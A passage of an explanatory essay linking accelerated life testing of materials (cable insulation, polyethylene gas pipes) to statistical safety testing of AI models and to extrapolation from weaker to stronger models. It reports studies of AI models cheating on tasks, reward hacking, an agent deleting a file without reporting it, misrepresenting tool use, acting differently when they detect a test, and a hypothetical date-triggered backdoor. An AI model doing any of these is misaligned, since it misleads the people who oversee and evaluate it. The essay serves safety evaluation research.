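Jacobson and Celina (2026) reviewed these rules for the Swedish energy research company Energiforsk in *Use, Limitations and Possibilities of Arrhenius Based Extrapolations for Long-Term Operation Studies*. They consulted specialists in Europe and the Americas and found no test or guideline that all of them accepted. Only Sweden and, to some degree, Finland seem to limit the acceleration factor itself. Other countries set a minimum test time or a maximum temperature, and some of these limits have been very loose. A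 1974 American standard allowed tests as short as 100 hours, which engineers used to represent 40 years of service, an acceleration factor of about 3,500.

Spång and Ståhl, whose 2013 report traced the Swedish figures to studies of cable insulation, accepted factors above the limit of 250 if supporting studies showed that the Arrhenius relation held between the test and use temperatures. Engineers adopt a limit because such evidence is hard to get, so a plant that grants this exception too easily loses most of the protection the limit provides.

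Jacobson and Celina judge the present test to be at the edge of what is justifiable, partly because an activation energy of 0.8 eV is not low enough to be safe for every material. In a large American collection of activation energies for polymers, about 13 percent of the relevant values were below 0.8 eV. Among values measured below 100 °C, the share was 37 percent, and the average fell from 1.04 to about 0.85 eV. Most of these low-temperature values come from measurements of oxygen uptake, which do not directly show when a material loses its strength.

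Activation energy can vary widely within one type of plastic. The 17 values listed for cross-linked polyethylene range from 0.69 to 2.79 eV, although all of them describe the loss of elongation at break. Additives, fillers, processing and the temperature range of the test can all change the result.

Instead of choosing an activation energy, engineers can calculate how high it would have to be for their conclusion to hold. If a material survives a test and they want to claim a life F times as long in use, the average activation energy between the two temperatures must be at least

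ln F/(11605/T_use − 11605/T_test)

The table applies this to a claim of 50 years at 50 °C. Jacobson and Celina discuss each of the tests, some only as illustrations.

| Test the material survives | Acceleration factor claimed | Activation energy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day at 120 °C | 18,000 | 1.53 eV |
| 2.4 months at 127 °C | 250 | 0.80 eV |
| 6 months at 119 °C | 100 | 0.73 eV |
| 6 months at 137 °C | 100 | 0.60 eV |
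| 10 years at 100 °C | 5 | 0.33 eV |

The one-day test supports the claim only if the activation energy is unusually high, while the ten-year test supports it for almost any known polymer. Researchers in an American programme on nuclear cables argued this way about a rubber insulation that took about seven years at 99 °C to reach the end of its practical life. It would last less than 60 years at 50 °C only if its average activation energy were below about 0.46 eV. Such low values do occur, for example in nylon, but the researchers no longer had to assume that the Arrhenius line was perfectly straight.

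Jacobson and Celina recommend assuming 0.73 eV for unknown materials, limiting the acceleration factor to 100 and testing at no more than 120 °C. Engineers who assumed this lower activation energy but kept the factor at 250 would have to raise the test temperature for a 50 °C application from 127 to 137 °C, where a different mechanism is more likely. Reducing the factor to 100 as well lowers the test temperature to 119 °C.

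Jacobson and Celina also suggest testing at a second temperature. In their example, some samples spend six months at about 120 °C and others spend six months at 137 °C. Survival at 137 °C would provide some margin, because 50 years at 50 °C would then require an activation energy of only 0.60 eV. (They put it at about 0.58 eV, but use 0.73 eV for part of the calculation.) However, the second test exceeds their own limit of 120 °C, and surviving it does not prove that the material ages by the same mechanism at 50 °C.

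Some cable insulation would change state in any test that met even the revised limits. Cross-linked polyolefins often melt between 80 and 120 °C, so a test at 119 °C would age a material with a different structure from the one in the plant. If engineers tested at 80 °C instead and assumed an activation energy of 0.73 eV, the acceleration factor for use at 50 °C would be only 9, and they would need more than five years of testing to support a claim of a 50-year life.

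### The plastic gas pipes

A tenfold extrapolation can still go wrong, as gas companies in the United States found with polyethylene pipe. They had about 9,200 miles of plastic pipe in 1965 and more than 500,000 by the end of 1996. Plastic was cheap, light and easy to join, and it did not corrode. But nobody had decades of experience with it, so manufacturers needed a way to rate its long-term strength.

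The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brittle-Like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998) describes the method the industry introduced in 1963 to rate the long-term strength of pipe materials. Manufacturers put pipe samples under different internal pressures at 73 °F (23 °C) and recorded when each one burst. At least one sample had to last 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. Manufacturers then plotted hoop stress (the tension around the pipe's wall) against time on logarithmic scales, drew a straight line and extended it to 100,000 hours (about 11 years). They took the stress at that point as the material's long-term strength.

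In most of these tests, the pipe ballooned and then tore, which engineers call ductile failure. In some longer tests, a narrow slit opened with hardly any visible deformation, because a small crack had slowly grown through the wall. The rating method assumed that both kinds of failure followed the same line. In service, slits were far more common than ductile failures.

Suppose, for example, that ductile life follows the inverse power law with an exponent of 30, slow cracking follows it with an exponent of 4, and at one particular stress either would cause failure at 20,000 hours. Every sample that bursts within 10,000 hours fails by ductile tearing, and the points form a straight line. Extending that line to 100,000 hours gives a stress at which slow cracking would break the pipe after about 25,000 hours.

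Gas companies ran their pipes well below the rated strength, which hid much of this error. A later design factor of 0.32 limited the stress from gas pressure to 32 percent of the rating. In the example, a pipe at that stress would take about 270 years to crack. But if a rock pressed on it and tripled the stress at one point, it would crack in a little over three years, while the ductile line would predict 39 years. The design rules did not count such outside loads directly, because engineers expected the plastic to stretch and spread them out.

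The NTSB found that outside loads had contributed to many of the accidents. On 17 October 1994, gas from a cracked pipe exploded in Waterloo, Iowa, killing six people and injuring seven. The half-inch pipe, marketed by Century, was made in 1970 and buried in 1971. It cracked where it joined a steel main, probably because the soil had settled. In November 1996, a propane explosion in San Juan, Puerto Rico, killed 33 people and injured 69. The pipe there dated from 1982 and was poorly supported. In August 1997, an explosion in Lake Dallas, Texas, killed one person after a metal pipe had pressed against a plastic one made in 1970.

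These pipes failed 14 to 27 years after they were made, so the accidents do not directly show that the 11-year ratings were wrong. The evidence for that came from tests on heated pipe. By the early 1980s, the industry had realised that heat sped up slow cracking enough for it to appear within a practical test. The results showed that strength declined gradually at first, with ductile failures, and then much faster, with brittle ones. Raising the pressure had mostly accelerated ductile failure rather than the slow cracking that caused the brittle failures.

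Manufacturers could now use hot tests to calculate when the line would bend at 73 °F. This calculation was also an extrapolation, but a 1985 paper by the plastics specialist Stanley Mruk compared it with field experience. Of six polyethylene materials, those whose lines stayed straight to 100,000 hours had good records over as much as 20 years, while those whose lines bent earlier had poor or questionable ones.

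The standards changed in steps:

- From January 1986, the Plastics Pipe Institute, a manufacturers' organisation that published a list of materials and their calculated strengths, dropped any that did not show a straight line to 100,000 hours at 73 °F.
- In 1988 the standards body ASTM added the same condition to its rating method.
- From January 1999, the institute extended the condition to ratings at higher temperatures. If the line bent before 100,000 hours, the manufacturer had to accept a lower rating.

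By 1998 the institute had also endorsed a proposal to require no bend at 73 °F within 50 years, a period much closer to the time pipes spend in the ground. According to the NTSB, the industry raised its standards to match what the major manufacturers were able and willing to achieve.

The new rules did not apply to pipe already in the ground. The NTSB concluded that the old method may have overrated much of the gas pipe made from the 1960s through the early 1980s. After the NTSB's investigation, RSPA, the federal pipeline safety agency, issued *Potential Failures Due to Brittle-Like Cracking of Older Plastic Pipe*, a bulletin warning gas companies about older plastic pipe in general. Its Office of Pipeline Safety advised the companies to check Century pipe for leaks more often and to replace it where poor installation, repairs or the surroundings might have weakened it.

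### Testing and monitoring after the sale

In 1972, more than 20 years before the Waterloo accident, the Minneapolis gas company Minnegasco rejected the Union Carbide resin used in the Waterloo pipe. It had tested pipe from five suppliers, all made from this resin. The usual acceptance test lasted 1,000 hours, but Minnegasco kept its samples under pressure until they broke. None of the samples could consistently last 1,000 hours at 100 °F (38 °C), and they did worse at 73 °F than similar plastics already in use.

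Union Carbide's own laboratory notebooks showed an early change from ductile to brittle failure in this resin. The company had also left unfavourable results for a similar black resin out of its application for a listing. The employee in charge believed he could discard data he judged unrepresentative of the material. Union Carbide argued that the missing results may have been invalid, for example because of experimental error. Either way, a limit on extrapolation gives little protection if manufacturers can choose which data points to fit the line to.

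Midwest Gas, which supplied gas in Waterloo, recorded leaks but not the manufacturer of the leaking pipe. Its plastic pipe as a whole performed about as well as other materials, and this average hid the high failure rate of the Century pipe. After the accident, staff spent several months matching leaks to manufacturers before they could see the difference. The NTSB thought better records might have led the company to replace the pipe in time.

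Manufacturers can also get advance warning of failures by running a real-time ageing test alongside the accelerated one, under conditions slightly harsher than those in service. Without the harsher conditions, samples that start ageing when the product goes on sale would be only as old as the first units sold. For example, if a cable runs at 25 °C and the maker keeps samples at 40 °C, the samples age about four times as fast, assuming an activation energy of 0.73 eV. After five years they represent almost 20 years of service, or nearly ten if the true activation energy is only half as high.

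Real-time results are most useful if the manufacturer has decided in advance how to respond to bad ones. A company can replace a seal or a cable more easily than hundreds of thousands of miles of buried pipe. Manufacturers need more of the evidence before they sell products that are hard to recall.

### The cost of strict limits

Stricter limits on extrapolation require longer tests. To support a claim of 50 years, engineers must test for 2.4 months at a factor of 250, 6 months at 100, and 5 years at Evans's factor of 10. For a claim of 80 years, the times are 3.8 months, 9.6 months and 8 years. The satellite builders had only eight months, so at a factor of 10 they could claim less than seven years, although their components must last 10 or 15 years.

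Companies under commercial pressure may not wait for even modest tests to finish. Union Carbide began testing its gas-pipe resin in June 1968 and made the first commercial version in the spring of 1969, before any sample could have completed 10,000 hours. The company relied partly on results for the black resin.

Requiring long tests can also do harm by delaying better materials. Later polyethylene resisted cracking much better than the early kinds, and several gas companies told the NTSB that they knew of no such cracks in their modern pipe. If every new formula had needed five years of testing, companies would have kept burying pipe made from the older ones in the meantime.

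Jacobson and Celina therefore suggest matching the test to the consequences of failure. A single short test may be enough for a cheap part that is easy to replace. For a part that must work during a nuclear accident, they recommend extensive ageing studies, with scheduled replacement or monitoring if doubts remain. A plant can also approve a cable for 30 years at first and extend the approval as samples and cables removed from service provide more evidence. The plant can then use the cable without waiting for proof that it will last 80 years, but the owner has to budget for replacing it in case that proof never comes.

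## Accelerated tests of a single AI model

Researchers have begun to apply accelerated testing to AI models. In the simplest case, they test a single model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed, so it does not wear out. It can still fail unpredictably, because a language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time and usually picks each one partly at random. The same question may get a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on the next.

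The failure rate is the chance of failure per query instead of per hour. If a model fails once in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the failure, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will fail about a thousand times daily. The use level is the service's ordinary traffic.

### Three kinds of acceleration

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, distinguish three ways to accelerate a test, which they take from a 2023 paper by Hong and other colleagues:

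- Use-rate acceleration runs more task cycles.
- Input-data acceleration makes the inputs harder, for example by adding errors or by altering them to mislead the model.
- Environment acceleration makes the surroundings harsher, with bad weather for a self-driving car or faulty tools for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by operating software).

Running cycles more often should work better for a language model than for a toaster, because the model doesn't heat up. If every query starts afresh, the failure rate per query is the same at any pace. For an agent that remembers earlier tasks, calendar time also matters, because a year of tasks packed into a week leaves out the changes in data and software that a year would bring.

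The other two kinds raise the failure rate per query, so engineers would need an acceleration factor to calculate the rate in normal use. Pan and colleagues give no formula for one. They aim to learn how performance degrades and to check that people can detect, contain and recover from failures, which is closer to a qualitative test.

Their example of an accelerated laboratory test is a 2025 experiment by Zakaria Faddi and colleagues on an image classifier, a program that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The researchers altered the pictures with two standard attacks, which calculate small pixel changes to mislead the classifier. They varied the size of the changes and the mix of attacks, and counted the misclassified pictures. They also retrained the classifier during the test, so the model was not strictly fixed and its accuracy could fall and then recover. A statistical model tracked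 the discovery of errors better when it included the stress and the training settings.

The experiment measures resistance to two kinds of attack. Pan and colleagues report no error rate for ordinary pictures and do not compare their results with errors in actual use. Such a comparison would matter because a picture altered to mislead the classifier may exploit a weakness that blur or poor light would never trigger.

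They also describe a simulated test of a self-driving car, in which researchers injected errors into the software that detects objects and locates the car. Errors in one part caused errors in others, and models that treated the parts as independent fitted the results worse. Because the researchers chose when to inject errors, the test shows how errors spread but not how often they start on the road. Pan and colleagues make a similar point about recent agent tests with simulated tasks and invented faults. Field observations have to confirm the mechanisms before they can be used to estimate failure rates.

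Harder inputs can mislead even when they are used to find weaknesses. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising an agent on 80 tasks. The best beat the simplest by 3.75 percentage points on the first 40 tasks, but the advantage vanished on the other 40. The researchers also searched for types of task on which the advantage weakened, but those they found were too unstable to report as real weaknesses. With only 40 tasks in each half, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

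### Repeating the same prompts

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sends a model the same prompts many times. The method is inspired by highly accelerated stress testing of hardware but, unlike HALT, is meant to produce a failure rate.

Broadwater chose about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in AIR-BENCH 2024, a collection of safety tests. The four models, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, each answered every prompt 100 times at a sampling temperature of 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. A higher sampling temperature makes the choice of words more random. Another AI model judged the answers. An answer counted as a failure if it was harmful or gibberish, or if it did not explicitly refuse a harmful request, even when it gave no dangerous help.

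For comparison, Broadwater ran a shallow test with three answers per prompt at temperature 0, scored from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Gemma scored 0.978 and GPT-OSS 0.989, so they looked almost equally safe. With 100 answers per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5 percent of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8 percent. GPT-OSS did better in both tests, but the gap looked much larger with 100 answers.

The number of repetitions can't explain most of that change, because repeating a prompt makes its measured failure rate more precise but doesn't raise it on average. Under the scoring rule, which gives half a point for an answer without an explicit refusal, the failure rates at 100 repetitions imply scores of about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS. Gemma's 0.978 is too far above 0.88 to be chance, so the two tests probably differed in some other way, such as how Broadwater combined the scores.

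Repeating prompts reveals which ones fail occasionally. A prompt that fails 5 percent of the time has a 14 percent chance of failing at least once in three attempts and a 99 percent chance in 100 attempts. For all four models, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the test with more attempts per prompt.

In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), Broadwater reports that deeper testing changed the models' ranking, and that models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in failure rate. But the shallow test had already separated one model, which failed about 32 percent of the time, from the other three, which failed 7 to 11 percent of the time.

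The comparison also depends on what counts as a failure:

| Failures counted | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also answers without an explicit refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Most of Gemma's failures were missing refusals, while most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. As with hardware, one overall rate mixes failures of different types.

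Broadwater predicts failures in service by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This prediction holds only if users send queries like the test prompts, most of which invite harmful answers. If only one query in 1,000 were of that kind, those queries would cause about 20 failures per 100,000 queries overall. Broadwater says that the rates apply only to the conditions tested, and the study does not compare the test failures with failures in real use.

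### Why sampling temperature has no Arrhenius law

Broadwater treats sampling temperature as a stress, like heat in a test of electronics. The name comes from a real similarity in the mathematics. A language model gives each possible next word a score s, and the chance of picking that word is proportional to

exp(s/τ)

where τ is the sampling temperature. This has the same form as exp(−Ea/kT) in the Arrhenius relation. If two words have scores that differ by 2, the model picks the lower-scoring one 1.8 percent of the time at τ = 0.5, 7.6 percent at 0.8 and 12 percent at 1.

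The similarity holds only for the choice of a single word. A failure depends on a whole answer, which may take hundreds of choices, and each choice changes the scores for the next. No single energy barrier separates safe answers from unsafe ones, and sometimes the highest-scoring words lead to an unsafe answer. The Arrhenius formula gives a rate of zero at a temperature of zero, but every model in Broadwater's test failed at τ = 0.

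The results did not follow a common pattern either. In a preliminary test of Gemma on other prompts, the failure rate rose from 5.5 percent at τ = 0 to 6.8 percent at 0.7 and 7.6 percent at 1. In the main test, the failure rates of three models changed little between τ = 0 and 0.8, while that of GPT-OSS fell from about 8 to about 3 percent. Gibberish made up nearly four fifths of its failures at τ = 0, so always taking the top-scoring word may trap the model in repetition. Raising τ, the supposed stress, made GPT-OSS less likely to fail, much as heat reduces hot-electron damage in transistors.

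### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a small number of queries to a large number without raising any stress. It estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the unwanted behaviour. The few queries with the highest probabilities often account for most of the risk, and a larger deployment is likely to include queries with higher probabilities than any in the test.

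Let p be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assume that for large n the score satisfies

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

with a negative. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Solving for p gives

−ln p = C/nᵏ

where k = −1/a and C is another constant. This has the form of the inverse power law, with the number of queries in place of voltage. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

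Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 100,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, and the formula multiplies it by the same factor, 0.83, for every further tenfold increase in n. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst query in 100,000 is about 34 in 100,000. If chance had doubled the first measurement to 2 in a million, the forecast would be about 14 in 100,000.

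To test the method, the researchers had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all asking how to make it. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and the versions those models were trained from.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the 28 percent that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal distribution to all the test queries, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and was too low 72 percent of the time. The choice of distribution matters most in the tail,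 as it does for the earliest failures in a life test.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving them. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, and its average error was only about 1.5-fold.

Jones and colleagues estimate a failure rate only for a larger batch of the same kind of query. They assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their deployments were simulated, so nobody checked the forecasts against real users' queries. A new way of phrasing dangerous requests could spread after release and make the extrapolated line irrelevant, just as a masked failure mechanism does.

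### Altering the model to make failures common

Other researchers speed up failure by altering a copy of the model, then calculate the rate for the original. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shift the copy's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered copy

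If the copy gives a certain failing answer once in 10 attempts and the original would give it once in 100,000, the answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. The average weight over all attempts is an estimate of the original's failure rate. In effect, every answer has its own acceleration factor, which the researchers can calculate exactly, unlike in physical tests.

The researchers compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per query and found that their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. It can still miss a masked failure, because if the copy hardly ever produces a kind of harmful answer that the original can give, a small sample will probably contain none.

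An accurate rate for one query is also a poor predictor of the rates for similar queries. Across 25 rewordings of each query, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised the model Phi-4's rate from about one in a million to 19 percent.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, come closest to a life-stress line. They mix the word scores of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. The original's share of the mixture, α, runs from 0 to 1. They found that once the rate of harmful answers is below 50 percent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If the rate were 10 percent at α = 0.5 and 1 percent at α = 0.65, extending the line to α = 1 would give a rate of about 5 in 100,000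 for the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri could check this at the use level because generating 100,000 answers per prompt is practical with a small model. Their method matched direct sampling at identifying which prompts ever produced a harmful answer, using up to 30 times fewer answers. This result shows how well the method sorts prompts, which is easier than accurately estimating each prompt's rate of harmful answers. They warn that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold elsewhere.

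Both studies estimate how often the unaltered model fails on given prompts and check the result against that model, but neither shows how often such prompts occur in ordinary traffic.

### Comparing tests with real use

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) makes the comparison with real use that these studies lack. It compares two ways to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. One uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which is a form of stress test. The other replays ordinary conversations from the previous model's users and has the new model write the next answer, which amounts to testing near the use level.

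The researchers looked at 13 cases in which a misbehaviour's actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as often as guessing would, and the replayed conversations did so in 12. The researchers also fitted a line to earlier models' test results and actual rates, and used it to convert GPT-5.4's results on the difficult prompts into estimated rates. The replayed conversations still gave the better estimate in six of nine categories.

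OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that replay's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst estimate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, for example in how answers are generated or how tools respond. Overall, replay was not significantly more accurate than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model.

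Replay also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages, so OpenAI still relies on stress tests for rare but severe failures. Engineers heat components that rarely fail at room temperature for the same reason.

A language model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise with rubber seals or capacitors. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it classified 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of replayed ones and almost all traditional evaluations as tests. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, harsher and more artificial prompts could hide the failure instead of accelerating it.

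Repeating a test would not reveal a failure that depends on something absent from the test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Researchers could repeat prompts set in 2026 a million times without seeing it fail.

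## Extrapolating from weaker to stronger AI models

Developers often have to judge an AI model before anyone has used it for long, and sometimes before they have built it. Most of their evidence then comes from weaker models. If several models in a row have followed their instructions, a developer might expect the next one to do the same. The developer is then extrapolating across levels of capability (how difficult a task a model can complete), as an engineer does across temperatures or voltages.

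### Capability in the place of stress

Engineers usually test under harsh conditions and predict what will happen under mild ones. A developer who tests weaker models to predict how a stronger one will behave extrapolates in the opposite direction, as NASA did when it launched Challenger in colder weather than for any previous shuttle launch.

Engineers can usually treat a product's life in an accelerated test as a minimum for its life in use, but a developer extrapolating from weaker to stronger AI models lacks this safeguard. If greater capability never makes failures rarer, the failure rate of the tested models is the lowest rate to expect from the next model, not the highest.

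New failure mechanisms are also more dangerous here than in accelerated life testing. Solder that melts in a hot test spoils the data but won't melt in a customer's home. A failure that takes more skill than the tested models have won't appear in their tests and will first occur in the stronger model.

Suppose that models fail in two ways. With each new generation, they misunderstand instructions half as often and deliberately break rules, which takes skill, ten times as often. The table gives failures per 1,000 tasks.

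| Generation | Misunderstanding | Rule-breaking | Total | Predicted from generations 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.001 | 8.0 | |
| 2 | 4 | 0.01 | 4.0 | |
| 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 0.55 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first three totals lie within 2 percent of a straight line, but generation 5 has 19 times as many failures as that line predicts. The logarithm of the sum of two such rates curves upwards, so a straight line fitted to part of the curve underestimates the failure rate on both sides of that part. This error affects engineers extrapolating down to the use level and developers extrapolating up to stronger models.

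These numbers are invented, and no physical law makes the failure rates of AI models follow such curves. If one slow reaction controls the ageing, there is a physical reason to expect the Arrhenius relation to hold beyond the tested range. A developer has no equivalent reason to expect a curve fitted to weaker models to hold for stronger ones, and must also choose whether to plot failure rates against the number of weights in the model, the computing power used in training, or a test score. As with the four formulas for generator insulation, choices that give similar predictions for the tested models may give very different ones beyond them.

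Successive models are also different products, whereas an accelerated life test uses units of one design. Developers change the training data, training methods and intended uses from one model to the next. Extrapolating from the models' failure rates is therefore a bit like testing nylon at 100 °C and rubber at 120 °C to predict how a third material will fail. The closest AI equivalent to testing one design at several stress levels is testing a family of models trained in the same way at different sizes.

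Failures can distort the measurement of capability. In an oven test, unit failures don't change the temperature reading, but a model that cheats on a test gets a higher score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. Some models' scores were up to five times too high. On a graph of cheating against capability, these models would appear too far to the right.

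### Abrupt changes in behaviour

Accelerated tests rely on the failure mechanism staying the same across stress levels. Extrapolating from weaker to stronger AI models similarly relies on the stronger models failing in the same ways, only more or less often.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early experiment on this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Designers often reward something easy to measure (the proxy) instead of what they want (the true reward). The researchers wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting epidemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest between 100 and 10,000 times the size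 of the smallest.

For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those, it fell suddenly at a certain size because the larger networks had switched to a different strategy.

In one traffic task, a neural network controlled some of the cars merging onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks kept their cars stopped on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway drive fast, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took longer because of the cars stuck on the ramp. A researcher who had tested only the smaller networks would not have seen this behavior, and could not have recognized the problem in the larger ones from the average speed alone, since it improved.

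The insulin task shows a gradual failure. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive overall. At the study's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing a visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units.

Choosing a proxy that closely follows the true goal may not prevent such failures. In most of these tasks the two were positively correlated, yet larger networks still raised the proxy at the expense of the true goal. A correlation measured on one network's behaviour may not hold for strategies that network never uses.

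The researchers also tried to detect bad strategies by comparing networks with a smaller one that they trusted. They tested three detectors, each of which measured how much a network's choices differed from the trusted network's and ranked networks by how suspicious they looked. A detector's score was how often it ranked a bad network as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tasks. The best detector on each task scored at least 71 percent, but it was not always the same one, so a developer facing a new task would not know which to use.

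The experiment shows that a failure can appear abruptly as systems become more capable. It doesn't show how often this happens in today's language models, because the networks were small and the researchers chose rewards that were likely to be exploited. Even among these, four of the nine rewards caused no drop in true reward as the networks grew. A change can also look more abrupt than it is if researchers test only a few network sizes.

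### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Failures can also change in kind by becoming more or less consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether future models will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

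Their coding tasks give a simple example. A program that a model writes either passes a given check or fails it. If the model's programs pass with probability p, the formula becomes

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the variance, and its share of the total is p. If the model fails the check every time, the error is all bias. If it fails one time in ten, 90 percent of the error is variance.

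The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, whose models differ in size but share one architecture. The tests covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more inconsistent their errors were. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain the result, because longer attempts at the same question also had more inconsistent errors than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate.

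Model size had mixed effects on the consistency of errors. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally consistent or less so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The error in predicting each step fell smoothly as size increased, following a power law. Over whole sequences of steps, however, bias fell much faster than variance, so the remaining error became less consistent, a change that was not visible in the trend for single steps.

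Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable models working on hard tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If they are right, averaging repeated answers would reduce error. For example, if variance makes up 60 percent of the error, averaging 32 independent answers divides the variance by 32 and removes 58 percent of the total error. Nearly all the remaining error is consistent across answers. An agent that deletes files or sends payments can't average its actions because it can't undo them.

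However, their measure does not separate aimless mistakes from deliberate ones. If a model cheats on one attempt in ten at the same task and fails the check each time it cheats, most of that error counts as variance even if the cheating was deliberate. The tasks also had clear correct answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if a developer rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as other errors shrink. The traffic program had that problem. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the kind of failure to expect depends partly on how well the developer has specified the goal.

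### Cheating rates across models

If capability affected cheating the way heat affects failure in accelerated life testing, models of similar capability should cheat at similar rates. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat while completing ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

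| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from a report by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon came out a day apart in November 2026, and their rates differ tenfold.

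The table alone doesn't rule out that cheating declines as models improve. But the seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that the developer matters. Other tests show different trends. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 cybersecurity test runs per model, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 percent. Chance alone could produce the differences among the three GPT models.

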